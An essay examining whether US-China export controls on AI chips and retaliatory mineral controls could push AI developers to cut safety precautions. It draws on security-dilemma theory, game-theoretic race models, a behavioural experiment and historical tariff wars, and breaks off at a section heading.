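# Do Retaliation Spirals over Chips and AI Controls Make AI Development Less Safe?

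## How a chip control could lead to less careful AI development

Since 2022 the United States has blocked the sale to China of the most advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. It has done this through export controls, which are government rules that forbid a sale abroad or require a licence for it. China has retaliated with export controls on critical minerals such as gallium, germanium, antimony and the rare earths, which are used in chips, magnets and weapons and which the world buys largely from China. On 30 October 2025, in Busan, South Korea, the two countries agreed a truce that suspended parts of the conflict. According to Ganglani (2026), in *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*, the truce now runs until 10 January 2027.

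The dispute may affect AI safety by changing how fast each country develops AI and how much care its developers take. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that a contest to build AI as capable as the most competent humans carries three dangers: a rival may win it, it may start a war, and people may lose control of the resulting systems. They expect such a contest to set off "a race to the bottom on safety practices". It is harder to establish whether chip controls and the retaliation they provoke feed a contest of that kind. A control could frighten both sides into hurrying, but it could also slow the country that is behind and give the leader more time for testing.

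### Why chips and minerals are points of leverage

A frontier model, one of the most capable AI models of its time, is a very large set of numbers that computers adjust repeatedly to improve the model's output, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Rendall and colleagues describe how, for at least a decade, developers have steadily improved performance by using more data and computing power. Compute, the processing power available for training and running models, also limits how many experiments a laboratory can try and how many customers it can serve. A developer that can't buy good chips can use more of the poor ones, but this takes more electricity, engineering effort and time.

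Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the chips that train frontier models, and TSMC manufactures them, mainly in Taiwan. To print the finest circuits, TSMC uses extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML sells. American and Japanese firms make much of the equipment for the remaining steps. China has an AI chip designer in Huawei and a large manufacturer in SMIC, but SMIC has had to work without ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines. The American government can therefore badly hurt Chinese AI developers by restricting exports, provided the Dutch and Japanese governments also restrict exports of chipmaking machines.

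China's hold on minerals comes more from refining than from geology. Chinese plants produce nearly all of the world's primary gallium, which is used in radar and power electronics, and refine roughly nine-tenths of the world's rare earths, which are used in the strong magnets inside motors and missiles. Other countries have the ore but lack refineries, which take years to build and then have to compete with Chinese prices. Ganglani recounts that when China began to require licences for several rare earths in April 2025, the shortages threatened factory production in the United States and Europe.

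Chip controls hurt AI developers directly, while mineral controls first hurt carmakers and arms manufacturers and affect AI mostly through politics, by making a government more willing to bargain over chips or to treat the other side as an enemy. Both controls also lose leverage with use, since a customer who has lost a supplier once will look for another. The political scientist Robert Jervis described the general pattern in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), observing that leaders who see that trade gives others leverage over them may resist it, even when both sides profit.

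### The suspected chain, and where it can break

The worry about chip controls has four links:

1. One state imposes an export control on chips or on the machines that make them.
2. The other state retaliates.
3. One or both of them speed up their AI programmes.
4. Caution falls, meaning that developers or states spend less time and money on testing and safeguards, or become less willing to stop.

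Suppose, for illustration, that each of the last three steps has a 70% chance of following from the one before it. The whole chain would then be completed only about one time in three, so there is reason to check how each step might fail to follow.

A chip control can restrict very little in practice. Smugglers can bring chips into China, and a Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in a third country without importing any chips. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at these rentals, which suggests that officials thought the earlier rules had loopholes.

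A government may not retaliate against a chip control, or may only protest verbally, because cutting off exports hurts its own exporters and encourages their customers to buy elsewhere. China's first public response to the November rule was a commerce ministry statement expressing "strong dissatisfaction".

It is much less clear whether retaliation makes anyone speed up. Companies compete for customers and investors, and would hurry even without export controls. Talk of a race in Washington also has sources other than Chinese retaliation. Rendall and colleagues note that a congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024, the year before the rare-earth licences. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. A country short of chips may also be unable to go faster even if it wants to.

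In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis pointed out that one party may see as a reward what another intends as a punishment. His example was Br'er Rabbit, the folk-tale rabbit who begs his captor not to throw him into the brier patch, where he is at home. Jervis thought this was rare among states, but a chip control comes closer to it than most sanctions because it removes Nvidia from the market in which Huawei sells. It could hold back Chinese AI developers while helping Chinese chipmakers, which could slow AI development in the short run and speed it up in the long run.

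Finally, a faster programme isn't necessarily less careful. A laboratory can speed up by hiring people or buying chips without cutting its testing. Testing would suffer if the laboratory were short of time. If its closest rival is three months behind in capability, a developer that delays for two months to run safety tests loses most of its lead. By the same reasoning, the best argument for controls is that a longer lead allows more time for safety, though the front-runner could use the extra months to go faster instead.

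According to Jervis, opponents of a crash programme to build the hydrogen bomb thought the American margin of safety was so large that the country would be in no danger even if the Soviet Union pulled ahead. Advocates held that if the Russians got there first, "catastrophe becomes all but certain". The two camps disagreed about how bad it would be to come second. A government that fears second place in AI as much as those advocates did will find very little time for caution, however large its lead.

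### Two readings of a hostile move

The security dilemma, which was Jervis's starting point, helps explain why a state might respond to a control by escalating instead of giving way. Much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its shipping. The same navy could cut off German trade and seize German colonies, so Germans had reason to fear it, whatever the British intended.

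The dilemma gets worse when leaders don't know they are in it. Jervis's example is from 1949, when Secretary of State Dean Acheson testified to the US Senate that the NATO treaty was aimed solely at armed aggression, and agreed with a senator that no country without aggressive plans had cause to fear it. On that view, any Soviet objection proved that the Soviets had aggressive plans. An American official who regards a chip control as purely defensive can infer the same about China from a Chinese mineral control, and a Chinese official who regards the mineral control as defensive can infer it about the US from the chip control.

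MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a course handout based on Jervis's 1976 book, summarises his two models of how such conflicts grow. In the spiral model, one state punishes another to improve its behaviour, but the other becomes frightened or angry and behaves worse. The first concludes that it was too mild and punishes harder. In the deterrence model, one state mistakenly makes concessions to calm the other, which takes them as a sign of weakness, demands more, and may then dismiss a serious warning. Jervis's example of the danger of restraint is Britain in the 1930s, whose leaders thought Hitler had limited and legitimate grievances.

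The right policy therefore depends on what the other side wants, which its conduct seldom reveals. Jervis's *Was the Cold War a Security Dilemma?* (2001) stressed that the same hostile act can come from hope of gain or fear of loss, and that historians need the archives to tell which. Those archives are not available for Washington and Beijing in the 2020s.

The MIT handout lists some conditions that an outsider can try to judge. Firmness works best against a state that has large hidden aims and knows it. Concessions are riskier when the other state is strong, because it will credit its own threats for them, and when the thing conceded adds to its power to take more. The last two conditions count against conceding chips to China. China is strong, and compute, unlike soybeans, builds on itself, because today's AI systems help develop the next ones. But people disagree most about China's aims,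 and a judgement on compute doesn't settle that disagreement.

Jervis also described a bleaker possibility, the "deep" security dilemma, in which two states want only safety but can't both have it, for instance because each feels secure only with the larger army. If American and Chinese leaders each feel safe only when they are ahead in AI, better communication won't help much.

### Tit-for-tat and the misread move

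Game theorists study the same problem with the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In Herrera and Kydd's *Don't Look Back in Anger* (2023), a player gets 6 points for defecting while the other cooperates, 5 if both cooperate, 2 if both defect, and 1 for cooperating while the other defects. When the players meet repeatedly, cooperating can be the better choice. A famous strategy for sustaining cooperation is tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move.

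Two players who use tit-for-tat and never make mistakes will cooperate indefinitely, but one misread move is enough to end that cooperation. Suppose two states, A and B, cooperate by trading freely and defect by imposing restrictions. In the second round, B trades freely, but A mistakes something B did for a restriction.

| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State A | trades | trades | restricts | trades | restricts | trades |
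| State B | trades | trades (A sees a restriction) | trades | restricts | trades | restricts |

From the third round on, the two sides take turns punishing each other. Each averages 3.5 points a round, down from 5, and each believes it is only responding to the other. A second misreading can lead both sides to restrict in every round, which earns each of them 2 points a round.

The error can also be in the act itself, as when a ministry issues a rule that its head of government did not intend. This kind is easier to repair because both sides can come to agree on what happened. Wu and Axelrod, in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (1995), found that a contrite version of tit-for-tat, which accepts punishment for its own mistakes, restores cooperation quickly. Contrition fails when each side thinks the other started it, so Herrera and Kydd tested strategies that return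 to cooperation without an apology. The one they named after their paper does so after two rounds of mutual punishment, or after each side has struck the other once. With a 10% chance of each kind of error, it averaged 3.89 against a copy of itself, while contrite tit-for-tat averaged 2.17.

Against a player that always defects, however, the forgiving strategy scored 1.67 and its opponent 3.18. Forgiveness works well between two states that would both rather cooperate, but a state that would rather not can exploit it, which is Jervis's problem again.

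Tit-for-tat also can't fully explain the retaliation spiral people fear, in which each response prompts a larger one. Because each side only matches the other's last move, tit-for-tat can prolong a conflict but not escalate it. Escalation requires another cause, such as the belief, in Jervis's spiral model, that the last punishment was too weak.

To get out of either pattern, one side has to make a friendly move that the other believes. A costly signal is an action that shows intent because a state that did not mean it would be unwilling to take it. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. Leaders can sink costs, for example by mobilising troops, or tie their own hands with a public commitment that voters will punish them for breaking. Chip and mineral controls both cost the country that imposes them some sales, so they are fairly good evidence of resolve.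 They are poor evidence of motive, since a frightened state and an ambitious one might both accept the lost sales. To reassure a rival, a state would have to do something that only a state content with safety would do, such as letting inspectors in. Jervis recommended inspection for this reason, and also recommended splitting large bargains into small steps, so that neither side loses much if the other cheats. Inspection is harder for AI than it was for missiles because, as Rendall and colleagues point out, no one can easily count AI.

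### Four questions for each dispute

Because motives are hidden, the evidence has to come from what governments and companies did. The relevant parts of that record are those that help answer four questions.

A state may retaliate without being able to tell whether it is responding to a deliberate control, a rule that the other country's leaders did not notice, or a move it has misread.

The other side's reply fits tit-for-tat if it was equal in size, and suggests a spiral if it was larger. It also matters whether the other side replied in the same industry or in one where it had more leverage.

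If the dispute was contained because one side eased off and the other did the same, the spiral reading gains some support, whereas new demands after a concession give some support to the deterrence reading. The two sides may not need to agree on who was to blame to contain a dispute. Herrera and Kydd show that China and the United States punished each other after the Tiananmen killings of 1989 and then went back to cooperating, without ever agreeing on who had done wrong.

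The hardest of the four questions is how the dispute affected the pace of the restricted industry and, if the dispute concerned AI, how it affected caution. Answering it requires a comparison with what would have happened anyway. If a laboratory did little safety testing after a chip control, that is weak evidence about the control's effect unless the laboratory tested more carefully before.

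## Two arguments about chip controls and caution, tested with race models

People who want tight chip controls and people who want looser ones often share a fear that AI developers in a hurry will skip safety work. They disagree about whether controls give the leader time to be careful or frighten its rival into racing. Controls could do both, in which case their overall effect on safety depends on which effect is larger. Simple game-theory models of technology races show which factors determine this, but the real-world values of those factors can't be derived from the models.

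### The case for protecting the lead

The best-known advocate of controls inside the industry is Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. He wrote *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025) in response to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had just released models close to the best American ones at a lower cost. He argued that cheaper training doesn't reduce the need for chips, because companies spend the savings on training smarter models. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to require millions of chips and most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought smugglers might get tens of thousands of chips into China, but that a million would be very hard to hide.

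On this view, controls largely determine whether China will have such AI too. If China gets its millions of chips, it will, and Amodei feared that it would then pull ahead of the United States by putting more talent and money into military uses. If it doesn't get them, only the United States and its allies will have the technology, at least for a while. He thought this temporary lead might become a lasting one, since AI systems can help build better ones.

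That argument is mostly about power, and Amodei's later essays bring in safety. *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) defines "powerful AI" as a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can do anything a person working remotely could do. Quartz reported that the essay opposed selling chips to the Chinese Communist Party and proposed regulation meant to buy time without freezing progress. A few months later, *Policy on the AI Exponential* called for a coalition of democracies that would share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries. It also proposed a law under which independent testers would check the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that speeds up the other three. The government could block a model that failed.

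The two proposals complement each other. Compulsory testing slows the companies that must undergo it, and an American law wouldn't bind a Chinese laboratory, so a country with a longer lead can require more testing without falling behind.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made this link explicit in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*. In a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote, he wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the United States could "cash in" part of it to do extra work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend. He thought a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for this, but one or two months would not.

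How tight the controls should be also depends on how soon very powerful AI arrives. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right* (2026) discusses an argument by Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman for controls at every layer of the chip supply chain if AI is accelerating towards superintelligence. The commentary agreed that the right policy depends on timing, but argued that progress had plateaued and looser controls were therefore reasonable. AI has advanced quickly since then, so the same reasoning now supports tighter controls, at least for anyone who accepts that being first would be a decisive advantage.

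### The case that controls feed the race

Critics doubt that a government can slow its rival without changing the rival's goals. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), traces the American controls to a belief that whoever first builds AI as capable as humans will gain a decisive strategic advantage. He thinks this belief is dangerous because it spreads, and once officials in Beijing share it, neither government can let the other build such AI first. A government that suspects its rival is close might attack the rival's data centres, and China might move against Taiwan, the main source of advanced chips.

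Triolo also thinks the controls damage safety work directly. He thinks international safeguards can't work without Chinese companies and officials, and that American policy has shut them out. He recalls that in 2017 Amodei himself warned that a US-China race could create "the perfect storm for safety catastrophes". Triolo would relax controls on chips used to run models rather than train them, to build confidence between the two governments.

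Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and governance, puts more of the blame on how people talk about the race. According to Rendall and colleagues, he concluded that the story of China racing for superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". They also cite a 2026 paper he wrote with Yi-Ling Lu, Coleman Snell and Shakeel Hashim for the concern that racing makes both sides more secretive and joint safety research harder. Rendall and colleagues themselves worry that China may feel compelled to race if the story takes hold.

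Rendall and colleagues object to two of Aschenbrenner's assumptions. One is that China would not start a war to stop the United States from reaching superintelligence first. The other is that the American government would use its lead for safety. But the Trump administration has announced that it wants "global AI dominance" and, they say, has shown little concern for alignment.

Two of the same authors, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, had already defined racing in *Against racing to AGI* (2025). They say a racing state prioritizes both avoiding anything that slows its own AI development and slowing down its competitors. An American official who wants chip controls to buy time for safety has adopted the second priority but rejected the first. Officials in Beijing will feel the effects of the controls but will have to guess whether the American official also holds the first priority.

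Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma in which racing is defecting. They reject its payoffs because racing also creates risks for the winner. They also point out that a state's own conduct affects whether its rival races.

One can accept much of both arguments. The blogger thezvi, in *On The Adolescence of Technology*, agrees with Amodei about export controls but objects to an "aggressively adversarial framing". If the controls widen the lead and the rhetoric creates most of the fear, a government could impose the controls, drop the rhetoric, and avoid most of the fear. But Beijing would probably resent a chip ban even if Washington announced it politely, so it may be hard to have the controls without the fear.

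### A model in which safety depends on lead and enmity

The two arguments concern how far ahead the leader is and how much its rival fears its victory. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models both in a race between several teams to build a very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, the resulting disaster is equally bad for every team.

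A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e is its enmity. At an enmity of 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose every team knows every other team's capability. Call the leader's safety s, and call its lead over the second team Δ. To overtake, the second team has to cut its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its AI then succeeds with a probability of about s − Δ, so that is what overtaking is worth. If it stays put, the leader's AI succeeds with probability s, and the second team gets s(1 − e). It will therefore stay put as long as

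s − Δ ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing the race, so it chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or 1 if its lead is larger than the enmity. The teams' choices then form a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing only its own choice.

For example, a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.4 give a safety of 0.5. If the leader chose 0.6, the second team could overtake with a safety of just under 0.4 and get a payoff of the same size, more than the 0.36 it would get by staying behind. If the leader chooses 0.5, the second team gets 0.3 either way, so it has no reason to overtake.

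If taking every precaution would add ten months to a project, a lead of 0.2 is two months, and the leader spends five months on safety. It can spend more than its lead because the second team doesn't want a disaster either, and won't cut its own precautions below three months just to win.

Now suppose a chip control widens the lead to 0.3, which raises safety to 0.75. If retaliation and mistrust also double the enmity to 0.8, safety falls to 0.375, below its level before the control.

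| Situation | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the control | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Control works, enmity unchanged | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.75 | 25% |
| Control works, enmity up by half | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Control works, enmity doubles | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| Control leaks, enmity up by half | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.33 | 67% |

A control makes the leader safer only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity. Here the lead grows by half, so the control makes the leader less safe if enmity grows by more than half. A control that leaks badly is the worst case, because it provokes the rival without holding it back.

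The same rule applies to relaxing a control. Starting from the fourth row, a deal that let the lead shrink back to 0.2 would improve safety if it brought enmity below about 0.53. If the lead is larger than the enmity, safety is at its maximum, so widening the lead does not improve it.

Armstrong and colleagues gave all teams the same enmity, but the calculation above uses only the second team's. If the United States is ahead, the relevant enmity is how bad Chinese leaders think an American victory would be. The chip control probably affects that more than China's retaliation does. A Chinese mineral control makes Americans more hostile, which has no direct effect on the leader's safety in this model, but it could have an indirect effect if angry Americans respond with another chip control.

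### What the formula leaves out

For this question, the model's most serious omission is any reward for finishing earlier or by a wider margin. The leader therefore turns its whole advantage into safety, which Rendall and colleagues doubt would happen. Real companies earn money from releasing sooner, and a government that wants dominance may prefer a two-year lead to a one-year lead. If the leader spends only half of any extra lead on precautions, a control has half the benefit but creates just as much enmity.

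The leader's caution also depends on its lead over its nearest rival, and an American laboratory's nearest rival is usually another American laboratory. The condition above extends to rivals with different enmities. The leader has to deter each of them, so the smallest ratio of lead to enmity limits its safety. Suppose an American leader is 0.05 ahead of an American competitor whose enmity is 0.1, and 0.3 ahead of a Chinese one whose enmity is 0.4. The American competitor limits safety to 0.5 and the Chinese one to 0.75, so holding China back further would not raise the leader's safety. If the American competitor's enmity were only 0.05, the Chinese laboratory would set the limit. Chip controls therefore increase caution most if companies in the same country trust each other, or if their government makes them all follow the same safety rules.

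Armstrong and colleagues excluded enmities above 1, where a team would rather have a disaster than see its rival win. But governments may have that preference. Rendall and colleagues quote Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

The same reasoning applies when enmity is above 1. A rival that hostile would drop all its precautions if that let it overtake, so the leader's safety can't exceed its lead. More enmity then makes no difference, because the rival has no precautions left to drop. So if Beijing already regards an American victory as the worst possible outcome, a working chip control can only help in this model. The critics' argument requires enmity to be low enough that raising it would still make the rival less cautious.

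Finally, the race in the model happens in a single step, so the model can't represent a control that widens the lead at first and narrows it later. Nobody has measured enmity or leads in the model's units, so the break-even rule is useful for deciding what to look for in the record, but not for determining whether a given control met it.

### When a rival that is behind gambles

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the second team never actually wins by cutting corners, but its ability to do so makes the leader less careful. A wider lead always makes development safer in this model. That conclusion is less secure if the trailing team might really deploy a dangerous system.

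*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that each decide whether to deploy a risky technology before learning how to minimise dangers that threaten both states. When the states are only moderately hostile, or the laggard isn't very capable, the laggard doesn't deploy the technology unless it catches up. A gap between them is then good for safety, as supporters of controls would expect. But when the states are very hostile and the laggard is fairly close behind, it is willing to risk deploying an unsafe system, and the shared risk falls if it catches up.

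The effect of a chip control therefore depends on where the race stands to begin with, as well as on which country the control favors. If China is very hostile and level with the United States, a control that puts it slightly behind could lead it to gamble on an unsafe system. A control that puts it far behind could remove any reason to gamble, because even an unsafe system wouldn't win. A half-effective control could therefore be more dangerous than either a strict one or none. If China is only moderately hostile, this danger doesn't arise, and even a half-effective control reduces the risk.

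Stafford and colleagues found another effect that bears on Aschenbrenner's plan to use a lead for safety research. When neither state is deploying the riskiest technologies, making those technologies safer can tempt the states to use them, much as drivers with better brakes may drive faster. The added use cancels some or all of the safety improvement.

The laggard's gamble looks different if a disaster can be worse than defeat. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let the cost of losing control of superintelligence exceed the benefit of winning. Each of two states either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on the gap between them and on how much they fear a catastrophe:

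- If both fear it enough, both pause.
- If neither fears it enough, both race, and the temptation is strongest when they are nearly level.
- In between, both may prefer a joint pause while each worries that the other will cheat.
- If one is well ahead, it may pause while the other races to overtake it.

The last case partly supports both sides of the argument. A control that widens the gap could make the American programme more careful, as Aschenbrenner hoped, but leave the Chinese programme believing that hurrying is its only chance. Roussel and colleagues also found that pausing becomes easier as the winner's advantage shrinks. So if the American government convinces China that the winner will take everything, it makes a pause harder to reach, whatever it does about chips.

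### What rivals know about each other

Chip controls may also affect safety by changing how much each side knows. A Chinese laboratory that trains on smuggled chips has good reason to hide how many it has, and Rendall and colleagues expect a race to make both sides more secretive in general.

In Armstrong and colleagues' race model, secrecy can make a race safer or more dangerous, depending on whether teams know their own capability. They found, to their surprise, that teams are most careful when none of them knows any team's capability, including its own. For two teams whose capabilities can differ by as much as 1, with an enmity of 0.5, their formulas then give no risk of disaster. The risk is about 56% if each team knows only its own capability and about 42% if all capabilities are public, so openness is safer here than secrecy between rivals who know their own strength. At the maximum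 enmity of 1, openness no longer helps, and the risk is about 67% in both of these cases. Adding competitors also raises the risk. With public information and an enmity of 0.5, it rises from about 42% with two teams to about 67% with five.

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, reached a compatible result with a different model. When states learn about each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. On balance, races are safer when capabilities are public than when they are private, unless the race is highly decisive, meaning that a small advantage in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. More decisive races are usually more dangerous either way.

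This is a problem for Amodei's position. If a temporary lead in AI can become permanent, as he thinks possible, the race is about as decisive as possible. That makes being ahead more important, but it also makes it more dangerous for both sides to believe that being ahead is important. Emery-Xu and colleagues add that a race is more dangerous when the eventual loser has a larger effect on safety relative to the winner. A control that secures an American victory would do less good if a careless Chinese programme could still cause a disaster before it lost.

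### An experiment with paid players

All of these models assume that competitors calculate well. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in such a race. The researchers recruited 471 people online, and 340 completed the experiment. Each participant played a company racing against one other, and in every round both chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward by one step and Unsafe by one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last.

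Whoever had gone furthest won a prize worth £2. Unsafe choices also earned more in each round, but they built up a risk that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group, and a player who chose it half the time faced half that risk.

Players were no more careful at 90% than at 60%, though the researchers had predicted before collecting data that they would be. From the second round on, both groups chose Unsafe about 56% of the time. The 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose it 64% of the time. A separate test of each person's willingness to gamble didn't predict their choices either.

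The opponent's behaviour mattered much more. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were more than twice as high if the opponent had just chosen it, which would turn an even chance into about 70%. This fits the tit-for-tat pattern, and it appeared between strangers who had no reason to dislike each other.

The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, being one step further ahead lowered the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe while their opponent chose Safe, those further ahead were slightly more likely to choose Unsafe again. The effect of falling behind is also hard to separate from the effect of the opponent's choices, since a player can fall behind only if the opponent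 has chosen Unsafe more often.

Fernández Domingos and Han looked for both patterns only after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against reading the patterns as cause and effect. They didn't randomly assign anyone to be behind, for example.

The players are a poor model of governments. They had two minutes for each decision and a few pounds at stake, whereas a state has advisers, internal opponents and months to decide. A setback hurt only the player who suffered it, so the experiment left out the shared disaster that gives each state a reason to care about the other's safety. Two players who both chose Unsafe also earned twice as much per round as two who both chose Safe, so the game rewarded carelessness even when it gave neither player an advantage over the other.

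The matching result is the most likely to carry over to the chip dispute, because people copied a rival's risky choice even without hostility or much to gain. It doesn't show whether a chip control makes a rival careless, since no player could slow the other down. An experiment closer to the dispute would let the leader pay to hold its opponent back, then test whether the opponent became more willing to take risks than a player who had fallen equally far behind by chance.

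## Tariff wars of 1930, 2002–2003 and 2018–2020

Governments used tariffs to punish each other long before they used chips, and economists have measured the effects more closely than anyone has yet measured those of the chip dispute. In 1930, 2002 and 2018 the United States raised tariffs and other countries retaliated. No international body could judge trade disputes in 1930. The World Trade Organization (WTO) could in 2002, and both sides used it, but in 2018 both sides largely went ahead without it. Three cases can't isolate the effect of having such a body, because the state of the economy and American aims also differed. But they give some idea of when retaliation stays proportionate and when it escalates.

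### 1930: many replies and no referee

President Herbert Hoover signed the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act on 17 June 1930. Republicans had promised higher tariffs to indebted farmers, and members of Congress then traded votes until the bill protected much of industry as well. No foreign action had provoked it. The average tariff on dutiable imports rose by about six percentage points. While Congress debated the bill, 35 foreign governments and colonies officially protested, without success.

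It is hard to tell how many countries retaliated against the Smoot-Hawley tariff, because governments often raise tariffs in a depression to protect their own producers. The trade historian Douglas Irwin suspected that few of the countries that raised tariffs after Smoot-Hawley were aiming at the United States. The chip dispute presents the same difficulty, since a Chinese subsidy that follows an American control may not be a response to it.

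Mitchener, Wandschneider and O'Rourke (2021), in *The Smoot-Hawley Trade War*, tried to settle the matter with trade data. Their list of retaliators, taken mainly from a survey published in 1930, included Canada, Cuba, Mexico, Argentina, Uruguay, France, Italy, Spain, Switzerland and Australia, which together accounted for about 38% of American trade. They then collected quarterly trade figures for 99 countries and colonies and fitted a gravity model, a standard method for estimating how much any two countries trade.

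Their version controls for anything that changed a country's imports from all sources or its exports to all destinations in a given quarter. If Spaniards bought less of everything in 1931 because they were poorer, or if American exports fell everywhere, only an extra fall in Spanish purchases from the United States counts as retaliation.

By this measure, American exports to the retaliators fell by 28–33%, which Mitchener and colleagues narrowed to 28–32% in their 2022 journal article. Exports also fell by 15–22% to countries that had protested without openly retaliating, including Britain, Germany and Japan. The researchers interpreted this as quiet retaliation through quotas and boycotts. Some of the fall may have had other causes, because the countries that responded were more democratic than the rest and ran larger trade surpluses. The size of the fall in exports to retaliators is also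 uncertain, because the estimate roughly doubled, to 57–62%, when they left out colonies. The estimates still showed a clear fall whichever retaliator the researchers dropped.

Many of these governments had signed treaties that obliged them to treat all trading partners alike, so they targeted goods that mostly came from America. Cars suited this purpose because they were recognisably American and were bought by consumers, so restricting them didn't deprive local factories of inputs. Italy raised its car duties by 100–167%. Czechoslovakia allowed each favoured trading partner to sell it 750 cars, a limit that held back the Americans but not the French. Across the retaliating countries, America's ten most important exports to each one fell by about a third more than its other exports, and cars fell further still.

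Nobody limited how far countries could retaliate. Canada first put extra duties on 16 products that made up nearly a third of American exports to Canada. After an election in July 1930, a new government added an "emergency tariff" on textiles, farm implements, electrical equipment and meat. The United States had done nothing new in between, so the second increase was due more to the election than to American action.

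The tariff war of 1930 doesn't fit the definition of a retaliation spiral very well, because Congress did not answer the foreign tariffs with another round of its own. Many countries replied separately to one large American tariff increase, and there was no procedure for undoing any of these measures. American policy began to turn only in 1934, when Congress let the president negotiate tariff cuts country by country.

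### 2002–2003: a WTO case from start to finish

In March 2002, after more than 30 American steelmakers had filed for bankruptcy, President George W. Bush put tariffs of up to 30% on many kinds of imported steel, planned to last three years. The tariffs were a safeguard, a temporary barrier that WTO rules permit when a surge of imports seriously injures a domestic industry. The European Union and seven other WTO members complained that the United States had not met these conditions. *Definitive Safeguard Measures on Imports of Certain Steel Products*, a chronology by the Office of the US Trade Representative, gives the dates.

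| Step | What happens | The steel case |
|---|---|---|
| Consultations | The governments try to settle the matter themselves | The EU asked for talks on 7 March 2002, before the tariffs took effect |
| Panel | Appointed experts judge whether the measure breaks the rules | WTO members set up the panel in June 2002, and it published its findings against the United States on 11 July 2003 |
| Appeal | A standing Appellate Body reviews points of law | The United States appealed on 11 August 2003 and lost on 10 November |
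| Adoption | WTO members, meeting as the Dispute Settlement Body, adopt the ruling | 10 December 2003 |
| Compliance or retaliation | The loser changes its measure, or members can authorise the winner to retaliate | Bush ended the tariffs on 4 December 2003 |

The WTO aimed to finish a case with an appeal in about 15 months. This one took 21.

Retaliation authorised by the WTO must be "equivalent" to the harm that the illegal measure did, under the treaty text that Japan quoted in a proposal for reform. Spamann, in *The Myth of 'Rebalancing' Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice*, disputes the common view that such retaliation restores the balance between the two sides. But even a badly measured limit lets both sides know roughly where the retaliation will stop. Members have seldom needed to retaliate this way. By 2017, governments had brought over 500 disputes, and the WTO had authorised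 retaliation in fewer than 20 (Hinrich Foundation, 2017).

The EU chose its targets long before the WTO ruled against the American steel tariffs. In April 2002 the European Commission's *Proposal for a Council Regulation establishing additional customs duties* (2002) set out two lists of American goods. Safeguard rules let exporting countries retaliate early if imports haven't risen in absolute terms, and the Commission thought this was true of some steel products. It therefore proposed duties worth €377 million a year from June 2002, including 100% duties on citrus fruit, T-shirts, trousers, guns and pinball machines. Duties on a longer list would follow in March 2005, or five days after a WTO ruling against the United States if that came sooner.

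The EU's retaliatory duties could not exceed €626 million a year in total, the amount the Commission expected the United States to collect on European steel. The Commission estimated that the American measure affected at least €2.4 billion of exports, so the ceiling corresponds to an average duty of about 26%. To limit the harm to European buyers, it chose manufactured goods on which Europe was not "substantially dependent".

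EU foreign ministers backed the plan in June 2002. Trade commissioner Pascal Lamy then signalled a delay to the first list because the EU still hoped to settle, according to European Sources Online's *EU foreign ministers back European Commission proposal to retaliate* (2002). The EU never applied either list.

### Why Bush gave way

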